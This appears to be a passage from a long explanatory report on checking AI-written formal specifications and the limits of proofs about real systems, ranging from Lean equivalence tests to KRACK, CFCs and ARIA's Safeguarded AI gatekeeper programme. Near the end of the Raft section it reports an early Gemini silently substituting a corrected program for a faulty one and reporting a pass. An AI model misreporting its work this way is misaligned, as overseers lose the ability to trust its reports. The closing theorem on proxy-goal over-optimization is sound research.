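No program can always determine whether two Lean statements are equivalent, so the usual method is to look for a proof in each direction. As *ITPEval* (2026) describes it, a program writes a Lean file that assumes the first statement and has the second as its goal, then searches for a proof. It then swaps the two statements and searches again.

If the proof search is too powerful, this test accepts any two proved claims as equivalent. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational", which are equivalent in Lean.

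A family of tests called BEq therefore restricts the search. The original BEq first looks for a single library result that finishes the proof, then lets a language model try with only eleven of Lean's proof commands. BEq+, from *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*, replaces the language model with a fixed list of strategies. Even a restricted search can prove an easy goal without using the assumption. Li and colleagues assembled 100 pairs of statements with different meanings, many of them designed to exploit this weakness, and BEq+ accepted 54 of them as equivalent. *AIProver* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to check first whether either statement has a proof on its own.

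Li and colleagues instead restrict which proofs count. A proof must turn each statement into the other using only permitted steps, such as rearranging its logic, changing a variable, or rewriting part of it with an equation from the library. They asked GPT 5.6 Sol to prove both directions for 104 pairs that were not equivalent, and it succeeded on 43 and 45 of them under two of the four prompts. Their program checked the proofs and accepted none of these pairs. With the best prompt, it accepted 330 of 407 equivalent pairs (81%). The labels are somewhat biased towards the program, because Li and colleagues reclassified most of the 104 pairs as non-equivalent in a review prompted by their own programs' rejections. A person made each decision in that review.

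Two statements may be equivalent even when no proof of their equivalence is found. In the same study, BEq+ recognized 62% of the equivalent pairs from one benchmark, or only 49% if the original labels were right. Suppose two formalizers are each right 80% of the time, independently of each other. Both are then right for 64% of questions. If BEq+ fails to recognize 38% of those equivalent pairs, the user receives a false alarm for about 24% of all questions.

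Open problems make the failure even harder to interpret. For example, the correct version of Goldbach's conjecture easily implies the faulty version with truncated subtraction, but to prove the converse, a prover would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture itself. The prover's failure is therefore no surprise, and the user learns little from it.

It is more informative to compare the conditions inside the two statements, p + q = n and p + q − n = 0. A program that tries small numbers could find a case where they differ, such as n = 20 with p = q = 3, without making any progress on the conjecture.

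### Translating there and back

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) derive the second formalization from the first. An AI model translates a rule into logic, translates the logic back into English without seeing the original rule, and translates that English into logic again. An SMT solver compares the two formulas. If they differ, an AI model identifies the step where the meaning changed, and the system redoes that step and any later ones, up to three times.

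Amrollahi and colleagues tested this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Before repairs, the formulas matched for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the subject. After repairs guided by a diagnosis, they matched for 79% to 95%.

A matching pair can still be unfaithful. Suppose the first translation leaves out an exception. An accurate English description of the formula will omit the exception, and so will an accurate translation of that description, so the two formulas will match. If the second and third steps never made a mistake, the test would pass every error in the first. It can detect such an error only when a later step fails to reproduce it, for example because the model writes a more plausible rule than the one in the formula. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that a repeated omission passes and describe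 their method as heuristic.

A mismatch can also occur when the first translation is right. One of the researchers, without knowing the solver's verdicts, compared 25 original formulas with their rules. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and 1 had a minor fault. Of the 11 that had failed, 8 were faithful and 3 had a minor fault. Faults were more common among the formulas that had failed, as expected, but the sample is too small to establish much.

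The mismatches may be most useful as a sign that a rule is difficult. The rules that no repair method could fix often had nested conditions, exceptions, or thresholds that depended on something else. In other cases, the system's fixed vocabulary for formulas lacked a needed concept, and the two translations used different substitutes.

### Reconciling versions from different models

Formalizers that all work from the original question don't inherit one another's mistakes. Igor Rivin (2026), in *From 67% to 97%*, tested Harmonic's Aristotle on 823 problems from a classic analysis textbook by Pólya and Szegő. Aristotle produced a complete proof for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of its formal statements were semantically correct. One problem was to prove that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can balance any whole-number weight in exactly one way, using both pans of the scale. Aristotle proved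 that there is a way, but not that there is only one.

Rivin then built a system that reconciles the work of several models, and reports that 97.4% of its statements were correct, compared with 85.2% for the best single model, GPT-5.4. The number of problems with errors fell from about 122 to about 21. Rivin does not explain in the post how the system reconciles different versions or how accuracy was judged, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the comparison rather than from extra attempts at each problem.

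Amazon sells a service that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policies, such as an airline's refund rules. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the service, and a later version of the paper (An, Bayless and colleagues) gives newer results. The system first translates the policy into formal rules. Three AI models then separately translate each question and answer, and a solver compares their translations and checks whether the answer follows from the rules. By default, the system approves an answer only if all three translations agree. When they disagree, it shows the user two of them and a case that is possible under one but not the other.

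An and colleagues ran 563 questions with answers through the system three times each, for 1,689 decisions:

| | One translation | Three that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct approvals | 317 | 169 |
| Wrong approvals | 27 | 10 |
| Wrong share of approvals | 7.8% | 5.6% |
| Wrong approvals as a share of all decisions | 1.6% | 0.6% |

Amazon emphasizes the last row, which it reports as a rise in "soundness" from 98.4% to 99.4%. A system that never approved anything would score 100% on that measure, so An and colleagues also measure how many valid answers the system approves. The row above is more useful to a customer who has just received an approval, and it shows a smaller improvement. Requiring agreement removed 17 wrong approvals and 148 correct ones.

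One reason for the modest gain may be that the three models translate only the question and answer. They all use the same formal version of the policy, which nobody had reviewed, so comparing their translations can't catch mistakes in it. In a separate test on one airline's refund policy, after people spent several hours correcting the formal rules, wrong approvals fell from 2 to 0 and correct approvals rose from 11 to 20 out of a possible 44. The policy said a refund might be available for a delay of at least five hours, but it was unclear whether passengers who had flown anyway could claim it.

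### When two formalizers make the same mistake

Suppose that each of two formalizers writes an unfaithful statement with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, both are wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. More generally, if p is the error rate of each and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

> P(both wrong) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

If two formalizers are each wrong in 20% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both are wrong is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12%. When one is wrong, the other is also wrong 60% of the time, compared with 20% if their errors were independent.

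For an error to escape notice, the two wrong versions also have to be equivalent to each other. If one formalizer allows zero and the other swaps two quantifiers, the comparison will usually fail and the user will find out. Suppose that half of the wrong pairs match, and that the prover recognizes every equivalent pair:

| | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
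| Exactly one wrong | 32% | 16% |
| Both wrong but different | 2% | 6% |
| Both wrong and equivalent | 2% | 6% |
| Wrong share of matching pairs | 3% | 8% |

A user who relied on a single formalizer would be wrong 20% of the time, so comparing several formalizations helps even when their errors are strongly correlated. But a user who assumes the errors are independent will underestimate the remaining risk by more than half.

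Knight and Leveson tested this assumption for computer programs. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar reflections come from a threatening missile. They worked from the same carefully revised specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Across a million test inputs, six versions never failed, and each of the others succeeded more than 99% of the time. Yet two or more versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and eight failed together on some inputs. The students also gave similar answers when the researchers asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

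In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI systems. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake. The specification requires each program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. These programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger when the points are nearly in line.

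Using different AI coding systems reduced the overlap in failures only a little. Among pairs of faulty programs from the same system, 34 of 52 (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different systems. Taking a majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million.

Multiple-choice tests give a rough idea of how often two wrong answers match. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on questions both had answered incorrectly. On one leaderboard, with four options per question, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On another, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies built them, so choosing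 the two best formalizers does not give the most independent pair.

A formal statement can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so two wrong statements should match less often than two wrong answers. But some mistakes are especially easy to make. For example, two formalizers that both forget that Lean's natural numbers include zero will write equivalent false versions of Fermat's Last Theorem.

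Taking a majority vote among formalizers would discard much of the benefit of comparing them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, in a test of Colombian law, a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about nine tenths of the questions that the vote got wrong, some model had given the right answer and been outvoted. A user who investigated every disagreement would have had a chance to catch those errors, but would also have had to investigate many questions that the majority had answered correctly.

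### Errors in the question itself

If the question is worded wrongly, faithful translations will all contain the same error. Several careful formalizers working from Erdős's later wording of problem 124 would have agreed on the easy version that Aristotle proved. Comparing their translations would not have revealed the harder version in the earlier paper.

Formalizers can also all lack the same context. If they see only Axler's exercise about a vector space, and not the book's convention about scalars, they may all choose complex numbers. Giving each of them the whole book would help more than adding another formalizer.

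Comparison sometimes catches a flaw in the wording because one formalizer is less literal than the others. If a source contains a misprint, one formalizer may copy it while another silently corrects it, and the disagreement leads the user to the misprint. If a user asks for "a list in order" and one formalizer adds that the output must contain the same elements as the input, the user learns that the request was incomplete. But this works only if at least one formalizer adds the missing property. In a specification for a new molecule, the missing property may be a harm that neither the user nor any formalizer has considered.

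## Why do systems that were proved correct still fail?

Unlike a theorem about prime numbers, which is true everywhere, a proof about the software in a lift is useful only if the motor, sensors and brakes behave as the engineers expected. For systems that act in the world, the argument that meeting the specification achieves what was intended therefore also needs a premise about the world.

### Assumptions, specification and requirement

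The software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave made this premise explicit in the 1990s. Zave recalls that they couldn't write meaningful specifications until they had worked out what requirements were about, and they concluded that requirements are entirely about the environment in which a machine will operate. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, distinguishes three kinds of statement:

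- The *requirement* R is what the customer wants to be true in the world, for example that the lift comes to the floor where somebody pressed a button.
- The *assumptions* W are what is true of the world regardless of how the machine behaves, such as how far a lift car travels after its motor stops.
- The specification S is what the machine must do, stated only in terms of the signals that pass between it and the world.

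The three should fit together as follows:

> W, S ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ means that R can be deduced from W and S, with no other knowledge of the world. (Jackson writes E, for environment, instead of W.) If the deduction needs another fact, somebody has to add it to W, where others can question it.

In Jackson's lift, a sensor turns on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below a floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. Both facts belong to W. The specification S requires the controller to stop the motor when the sensor at the requested floor turns on. The car then stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. But if the brakes wear down and the car rises 12 inches instead of 8, it stops 3.75 inches too high, even though the controller has done exactly what S requires.

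A proof about the controller's program establishes only S, the specification. Jackson considers W, the description of the physical world, harder to get right. Engineers build computers so carefully that people can rely on the manual's description of them, but any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions.

### An aircraft on a wet runway

On 14 September 1993, an Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. Two of the 70 people on board died.

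The software that controlled the aircraft's ground spoilers, panels on the wings that help it stop, had to meet two requirements. The pilots had to be able to use the spoilers after landing, but the spoilers must never open in flight. The software had no direct way to tell whether the aircraft was on the ground, so it relied on two signs:

The specification (S) allows the spoilers to open only if each main landing gear carries at least 6.3 tons or the wheels are turning faster than 72 knots. The assumption about the world (W) is that an aircraft moving fast along the runway meets at least one of these conditions.

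The pilots had banked the aircraft to allow for a crosswind, so the right wheels touched down nine seconds before the left ones. During those seconds, the left landing gear carried no weight and the right wheels slid on the water without reaching the required speed. W was false, so the spoilers stayed shut, as S required. The pilots could not override the software.

Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* suggests that the accident might have resulted from the false assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. O'Reilly's textbook excerpt *12.2 Safety requirements* says that the program contained no errors but the specification was incomplete, because it didn't allow for a rare situation. The two diagnoses are compatible, because S guaranteed R only under the false assumption. If a true description of wet runways replaces that assumption, S is too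 weak, and the engineers have to change S because they can't change how tyres behave on water.

The inquiry found that the program met S, so a formal proof of this would not have helped. The investigators mostly blamed the crew's decisions rather than the braking logic, and the crew had received outdated information about the wind.

Writing such rules formally can still help people notice what is missing. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin translated the flight manual's description of the brakes into formal diagrams, which helped identify ambiguities and gaps in that description.

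Van Lamsweerde recommends a more systematic search for false assumptions, in which the engineer negates each assumption and looks for circumstances that would make the negation true. One of his examples is a car whose controller releases the handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver presses the accelerator. The air conditioning can also speed up the engine, so on a hot day a controller that met its specification could release the handbrake when the driver didn't want to move. The method starts from written assumptions, so it may miss one that nobody noticed making.

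### Two proofs about Wi-Fi

In October 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven published KRACK, an attack on WPA2, the standard that protected nearly all secured Wi-Fi networks. An attacker within range could read data that users believed was encrypted. WPA2 had this weakness for more than a decade before anyone noticed, even though researchers had proved both of its main parts secure.

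The first part is a handshake, an exchange of four messages in which a device and an access point agree on a fresh key. The second part encrypts the data. It numbers the packets from 0 and combines each one with a stream of bits computed from the key and the packet's number. If two packets have the same key and number, they get the same stream, and somebody who knows the contents of one can work out the contents of the other.

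In simplified form, the two theorems were:

1. The handshake produces a key that stays secret, even if an attacker alters or repeats messages.
2. If the key is secret and no packet number repeats under it, the encrypted data is safe.

The conclusion that WPA2 keeps data safe requires a third statement, that no packet number repeats under the same key. Nobody had proved it, and it was false. If the device's reply to the third handshake message is lost, the access point resends that message. Many devices responded by reinstalling the same key, which reset the packet number to zero. Either radio noise or a deliberate attack could cause this.

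The missing property is that a device installs each key only once. The handshake proofs did not model installation, so they did not cover when or how often it should happen. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), concludes that people had studied the handshake and the encryption closely in isolation but apparently never together. In the notation above, "no number repeats" belonged to W for the encryption and should have been part of R for the handshake.

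Green also criticizes the standard. Its publisher, the engineering association IEEE, makes its standards hard for outside researchers to obtain, and this one had no formal description of the states a device goes through during the handshake. Programmers had to rely on fragments of pseudocode scattered through the document, and following them led to the vulnerable behaviour. The standard also suggested erasing the key from memory after installing it. This was a sensible precaution, but it made the vulnerability worse on some Android and Linux devices, because when they later "reinstalled" the key, they installed a string of zeros.

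What the researchers had proved about the handshake remained true, because KRACK doesn't reveal the key or the Wi-Fi password or let an attacker forge handshake messages. Galois, a company that does formal verification, makes this point in its response, *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, and argues that the proofs intentionally left out key installation. It compares a good proof to smoothing the air bubbles out of one area of an adhesive sheet, so that the next person knows the area is clear and can work elsewhere. This works only if the description of the area is accurate. Galois admits that researchers are tempted to announce that they "have proved this protocol secure" when they have proved something narrower, and that readers who believe them may stop looking for flaws.

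Vanhoef found the flaw while reading code to check a claim for another paper. He noticed a function that installs the key and wondered what would happen if the program called it twice. Software updates fixed the problem without replacing WPA2 by ensuring that a device installs a key only once.

### Sixteen bugs around verified code

A proof that a program meets S has assumptions of its own. With P for the program and H for everything it runs on, including the operating system, the network and the hardware, the full argument has two steps:

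> P, H ⊢ S
>
> W, S ⊢ R

A mistake in H undermines the first step in the same way that a mistake in W undermines the second.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for such mistakes in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each one, several servers keep copies of the same data and have to remain consistent when messages get lost or, for some of the systems, when a server crashes. The researchers read the code, compared the systems with one another, and tested them with simulated network and disk faults. They found 16 bugs:

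| Location | Bugs | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting code: communication | 5 | Wrong assumptions about the network or the format of requests |
| Connecting code: disk | 3 | Wrong assumptions about what survives a crash |
| Connecting code: resource limits | 3 | Messages or memory use exceeded a limit |
| Verification tools | 3 | Two could report success wrongly, and one stopped the prover from running |
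| Specification and tests | 2 | A missing property and a check that always passed |

The first eleven bugs involve what Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, the code that connects the verified program to the network and the operating system. Nine of them made servers crash or hang.

Chapar is a clear example of a system that failed because of a false assumption. The algorithm it implements assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. When the network duplicated an old update, a server applied it again and overwrote newer data. A user could then see the reply to a message without seeing the message itself, an inconsistency the system was supposed to prevent. Chapar's developers replied that the guarantee holds if the communication properties in their model hold. This is correct, but the proof missed the bug because the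 servers' actual communication lacked those properties. The developers suggested several fixes, including a different way of sending messages.

Verdi's connecting code periodically saved a snapshot of the data to disk, but it erased the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. Another Verdi bug occurred in code generated from the verified program. When a recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind, a function on the server helping it catch up ran out of memory and crashed that server. The function was logically correct, but nobody had proved how much memory it needed.

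IronFleet's specification didn't require servers to recognize duplicate requests, although its program did recognize them. Networks can deliver a request twice, so without this check, a request to add 1 to a counter might add 2. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the check, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers confirmed this but did not consider it a bug. They said they already knew about it, that their definition of consistency did not include this property, and that the application using IronFleet could remove duplicates itself. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. A programmer who assumed the usual guarantee would have learned otherwise only by reading the specification closely, and Fonseca and colleagues note that the gap wasn't obvious to them at first.

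The faulty check was in a sample program for Chapar. In the program, one user uploads a photo and then posts a message about it. The program should have confirmed that anyone who can see the message can also see the photo. Instead it checked for the message again, so the check could never fail.

The most alarming bug was in one of IronFleet's tools, which ran the verifier but stopped reading its output before the line that would have reported a prover crash. When a packaging mistake made the prover crash, the tool declared every program verified, including programs that asserted a falsehood. A simple defence is to give the verifier something false from time to time and check that it reports an error.

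Fonseca and colleagues note that the serious tool bugs were outside the core that reasons about proofs. Cores have bugs too, as Lean's kernel did in 2026. At one recent count, the public issue list for Agda, another proof assistant, had 9 open and 74 closed reports of ways to prove a falsehood.

### Assumptions about hardware

In 2009, the developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, announced a formal proof that its C code meets its specification. They stated that the proof assumed that the hardware, the parts written in assembly language, and the compiler, which turns C into machine instructions, were correct. Later work compared the compiled program with the C code for some processors, so users of those versions no longer had to trust the compiler.

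Removing the assumption about hardware is harder because a proof can only cover a model of a chip, not the chip itself. In a natural model of memory, a stored value changes only when a program writes to it. In 2014, researchers showed that on many ordinary memory chips, repeatedly accessing one row of cells can change bits in neighbouring rows. This effect, known as Rowhammer, can make one of the assumptions of seL4's proof false on a computer with such a chip, even though it is not a flaw in the code or the proof. The proof then can't guarantee what the kernel will do.

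Buyers can use each item on the seL4 developers' list to work out what else to check. For example, someone using seL4 in a vehicle can ask the chip's manufacturer about memory errors. WPA2 users had no comparable list for the whole standard, although the encryption theorem did include an explicit condition on packet numbers.

### When the running code is not the proved code

Sometimes the proof covers only a design. Raft, the method Verdi uses to keep its servers consistent, has a formal specification that many programmers have used as a starting point for ordinary, unverified code. *Finding bugs in raft implementations*, a 2026 post by the software-testing company Antithesis, reports bugs in such code. It concludes that the finished system is only as reliable as the assumptions of the people or AI models that wrote it, and that a formal specification rarely covers everything a working system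 does. Antithesis has a commercial interest in testing, but it also estimates that programmers would have introduced many times more bugs without a formal specification.

AI systems can create the same gap when they translate an existing program into a form that is easier to verify. If the translation differs from the original, a proof about the translation establishes little about the program that people run. An early version of Google's Gemini made a similar substitution in an informal test. When asked to write a test for a deliberately faulty sorting program, it silently corrected the program, tested its own version, and reported a pass.

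### Bugs that the proofs prevented

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on their study. They looked specifically for mistakes in how the three systems implemented their protocols, the rules by which servers agree with one another, and found none, even though these protocols are notoriously difficult to program. They then examined a year of bug reports from four unverified systems in practical use and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system.

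The numbers are not directly comparable, because the verified systems were prototypes with few features, while the others were much larger and had many users to report problems. Still, there is good reason to expect fewer bugs in verified code. One mistake is enough to cause a failure in an ordinary program, but a mistake that breaks a listed property of a verified component can remain only if a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides it.

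Fonseca and colleagues cite a study in which Yang and others tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, including 11 in CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof. Yang and others concluded that verification reduces bugs but doesn't replace testing.

Proof attempts can also find flaws before a system is in use. According to Galois, two researchers analysing an early version of WPA2 found a problem, which led to an improvement in the standard. Formal methods also found several serious vulnerabilities in programs that encrypt web traffic.

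How much a proof improves a system depends on how much of the system it covers. Only 12 of the 555 bug reports that Fonseca and colleagues sampled from the unverified systems, about 2%, were for protocol bugs. About 70% of the reports were for bugs in management tools or in data storage on single machines, which none of the three proofs covered. Covering more of the code does seem to help. IronFleet had the least unverified code of the three systems, and the researchers found no bugs in its connecting code.

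## Can a list of harms be complete for something an AI designs?

Fermat's Last Theorem is only about whole numbers, so a formal statement can express the whole question. But a customer who asks for a new refrigerant wants a substance that cools without poisoning anyone, starting fires, corroding pipes or causing any other serious damage. "Any other serious damage" has no natural limit, and a specification can exclude only the kinds of damage that somebody has thought of and can model. One name for this difficulty is the open-world problem.

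### Chlorofluorocarbons

In the 1920s, household refrigerators used poisonous gases such as ammonia, methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide, and leaks killed people. In 1928 a team led by Thomas Midgley at General Motors looked for a replacement and chose CFC-12, a chlorofluorocarbon. It boils at about −30 °C, doesn't burn, and is not toxic at ordinary concentrations. In 1930 Midgley demonstrated the last two properties to an audience of chemists by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it.

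CFC-12 had every property on the team's list. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that such gases drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then attacks the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light:

> Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
>
> ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom emerges from the second reaction unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. In 1985 British scientists reported severe seasonal ozone losses over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to cut production of the gases.

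Suppose an AI system had designed CFC-12 in 1930 and proved that it met the list. The proof would have been correct, but the list would have left out damage to the ozone layer. A more careful reviewer could not have added it, because Sydney Chapman published the first chemical theory of how the ozone layer forms only that year, and nobody connected chlorine with the layer until the 1970s.

The properties on the list also contributed to the damage. CFC-12 is safe in a kitchen because it hardly reacts with anything, and for the same reason it survives long enough to reach the stratosphere. Manufacturers later replaced such gases with hydrofluorocarbons, which don't destroy ozone. Many of these turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut them too.

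### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Tegmark and Omohundro say that an AI system that designs biochemicals should withhold any design that is not "provably safe for humans". They compare this with drug approval, where a company has to satisfy a regulator before it can sell a drug. But regulators rely on trials in people and keep collecting reports of side effects after approval, so they don't need a complete list of harms in advance. Tegmark and Omohundro leave requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" for later and suggest starting with easier ones, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

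A larger group, including both of them, developed the idea into a general framework. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a system with three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing how well the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

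For each state of the world and each action, the world model gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Using a set lets the modeller leave some probabilities open instead of guessing them. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of a world model and a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. The verifier calculates or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result is in a permitted range.

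One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification requires it to reject sequences that could help produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances harmful to health. The world model relates molecular structure to disease. A refrigerant designer with a similar model and specification would have approved CFC-12, because a model of how molecules cause disease does not cover ozone depletion in the stratosphere.

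Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all future effects that are relevant to the specification. If the specification mentions only poisoning and fire, ozone is not relevant and the model can omit it. If the specification instead excludes all harm to human health, the model has to cover every route to such harm, including the one from a leaking refrigerator through the ozone layer to skin cancer. A broader specification therefore moves the problem of completeness into the world model. Even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, on facts about human cells that physics alone does not determine.

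### Dickson's objections and the replies

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024), the most detailed critique of these proposals, starts from the fact that a proof about a physical system, like one about a chip, covers only a model of it. For example, engineers formally checked the Mars rover Perseverance's landing software but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis software accounted for only about 20% of the risk.

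Dickson considers most of the serious threats from AI too complex to model. Predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022, researchers were close to their limit when simulating 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data about the particular body, and scientists at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to record a millionth of one human brain. Even with a proof that a DNA machine is safe, a buyer would have to check whether the machine on the bench matches the one in the proof.

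A commenter on Dickson's essay calls this objection a straw man, because the proposals include narrower goals, such as machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That goal is much easier, since somebody can list the pathogens and a program can compare sequences with the list. But a list doesn't cover a dangerous sequence that nobody has put on it. Dalrymple and colleagues' example of DNA screening goes well beyond a list of known pathogens, so Dickson's objection applies to it.

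Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Reality is partly unknown as well as complicated. For example, biologists still don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Adding a world model doesn't remove the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent their time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

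In a 2025 reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann argues that a model can be reliable without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct even if nobody knows the actual temperature. Such a model is a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that the behaviour it allows includes everything that can really happen. It doesn't require complete data about the starting conditions, which answers one of Dickson's points.

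This works well for a quantity that the modeller knows about but can't predict. It is less helpful for CFC-12. If a chemist in 1930 had left the upper atmosphere out of the model, the model would have been unsound. If the chemist had included it and allowed for any possible effect on it, the model would have been sound, but the chemist couldn't have used it to prove any refrigerant safe. To rule out disaster for some refrigerants, the chemist would have needed chemistry that nobody yet knew. In a comment on the reply, one critic calls it "risible" to claim that sound models can be precise enough to be useful, and another commenter asks how anyone would build one for human psychology.

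Dickson also accuses the proposals' supporters of promising zero failure rates. Martinez Suñe replies that the framework allows the specification to include probabilities, so a proof may establish only that harm is unlikely. This is true of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, but Tegmark and Omohundro make stronger claims, including that such proofs appear to be the only hope for a guaranteed way to control advanced AI.

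Dalrymple and colleagues offer two general defences of world models. One is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a model at least makes explicit those the modeller is aware of. The other is that if AI systems can ever plan well enough to threaten humanity, it must also be possible to build accurate models of the world. The second defence covers only harm that an AI plans, whereas Midgley's team damaged the stratosphere without any model of it.

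*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suggests that a proof of safety could become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. A much smaller discovery can be enough, since chemists needed no new laws of physics to find that CFC-12 depletes the ozone layer.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, planned to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees in fields where mistakes are dangerous. The programme also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

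In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said the agency had cancelled the next round of funding for specialized AI systems because general-purpose models had improved so quickly that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

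Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser, and ARIA has put Ammann in charge. Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves £18 million from the cancelled work to tools for building and checking formal models. It also replaces the goal of early international agreement on gatekeepers, which Ammann now considers less likely, with the goal of making society more resilient. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

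Cybersecurity is common ground between the two sides. Dickson expects verified code to be valuable for infrastructure, and some of the commenters who doubt the wider proposal support using AI to improve software security. ARIA said it changed its plan because AI was progressing quickly and the prospects for agreement were poor, so the new plan is not a concession to the critics. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to medical devices, robots that work near people, and models of epidemics and the climate, though she suggests that for scientific models the tools may have to check consistency instead of correctness. Her list of possible applications doesn't include proving that a newly designed molecule is harmless.

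### When a goal leaves something out

An omission matters more when an AI system pursues the listed properties as far as it can. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about this. In its model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world, but limited resources prevent them from all increasing at once. The person gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of these attributes.

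For example, let a, b and c be shares of 12 units of a resource, and let the person's utility, a measure of how good the result is for them, be

> U = ln a + ln b + ln c, where a + b + c = 12

The best division is 4 units each, which gives U = 3 ln 4 ≈ 4.16. Suppose the robot maximizes only ln a + ln b. Whatever c is, the robot does best by dividing the rest equally between a and b, and it can always improve its score by taking a little more from c.

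| c | a and b | Robot's score | Person's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 0.1 | 5.95 | 3.57 | 1.26 |
| 0.01 | 5.995 | 3.58 | −1.02 |
| 0.001 | 5.9995 | 3.58 | −3.32 |

Reducing c from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the score by 0.015 and lowers the utility by 2.29. The score cannot exceed 2 ln 6, or about 3.58, but the utility falls without limit as c approaches zero.

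The robot may do some good first. If it started with a = b = 1 and c = 10, and kept a and b equal, it would raise utility from 2.30 to 4.16 before utility began to fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a similar example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but tell the system to maximize only the first two. Overall utility rises at first and then falls.

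The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The person's utility and the use of resources both increase with every attribute, and the robot's score increases with every attribute it mentions. All three change continuously.
- The robot optimizes completely, so its score approaches the highest possible value.
- For any level of utility, the possible states that reach that level form a compact set. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level.
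- At least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough.

Under these conditions, whichever attributes the goal leaves out, the robot eventually pushes the person's utility down to any level, however low, if the unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. The third condition is also necessary, because without it some incomplete goals might not lead to this result.
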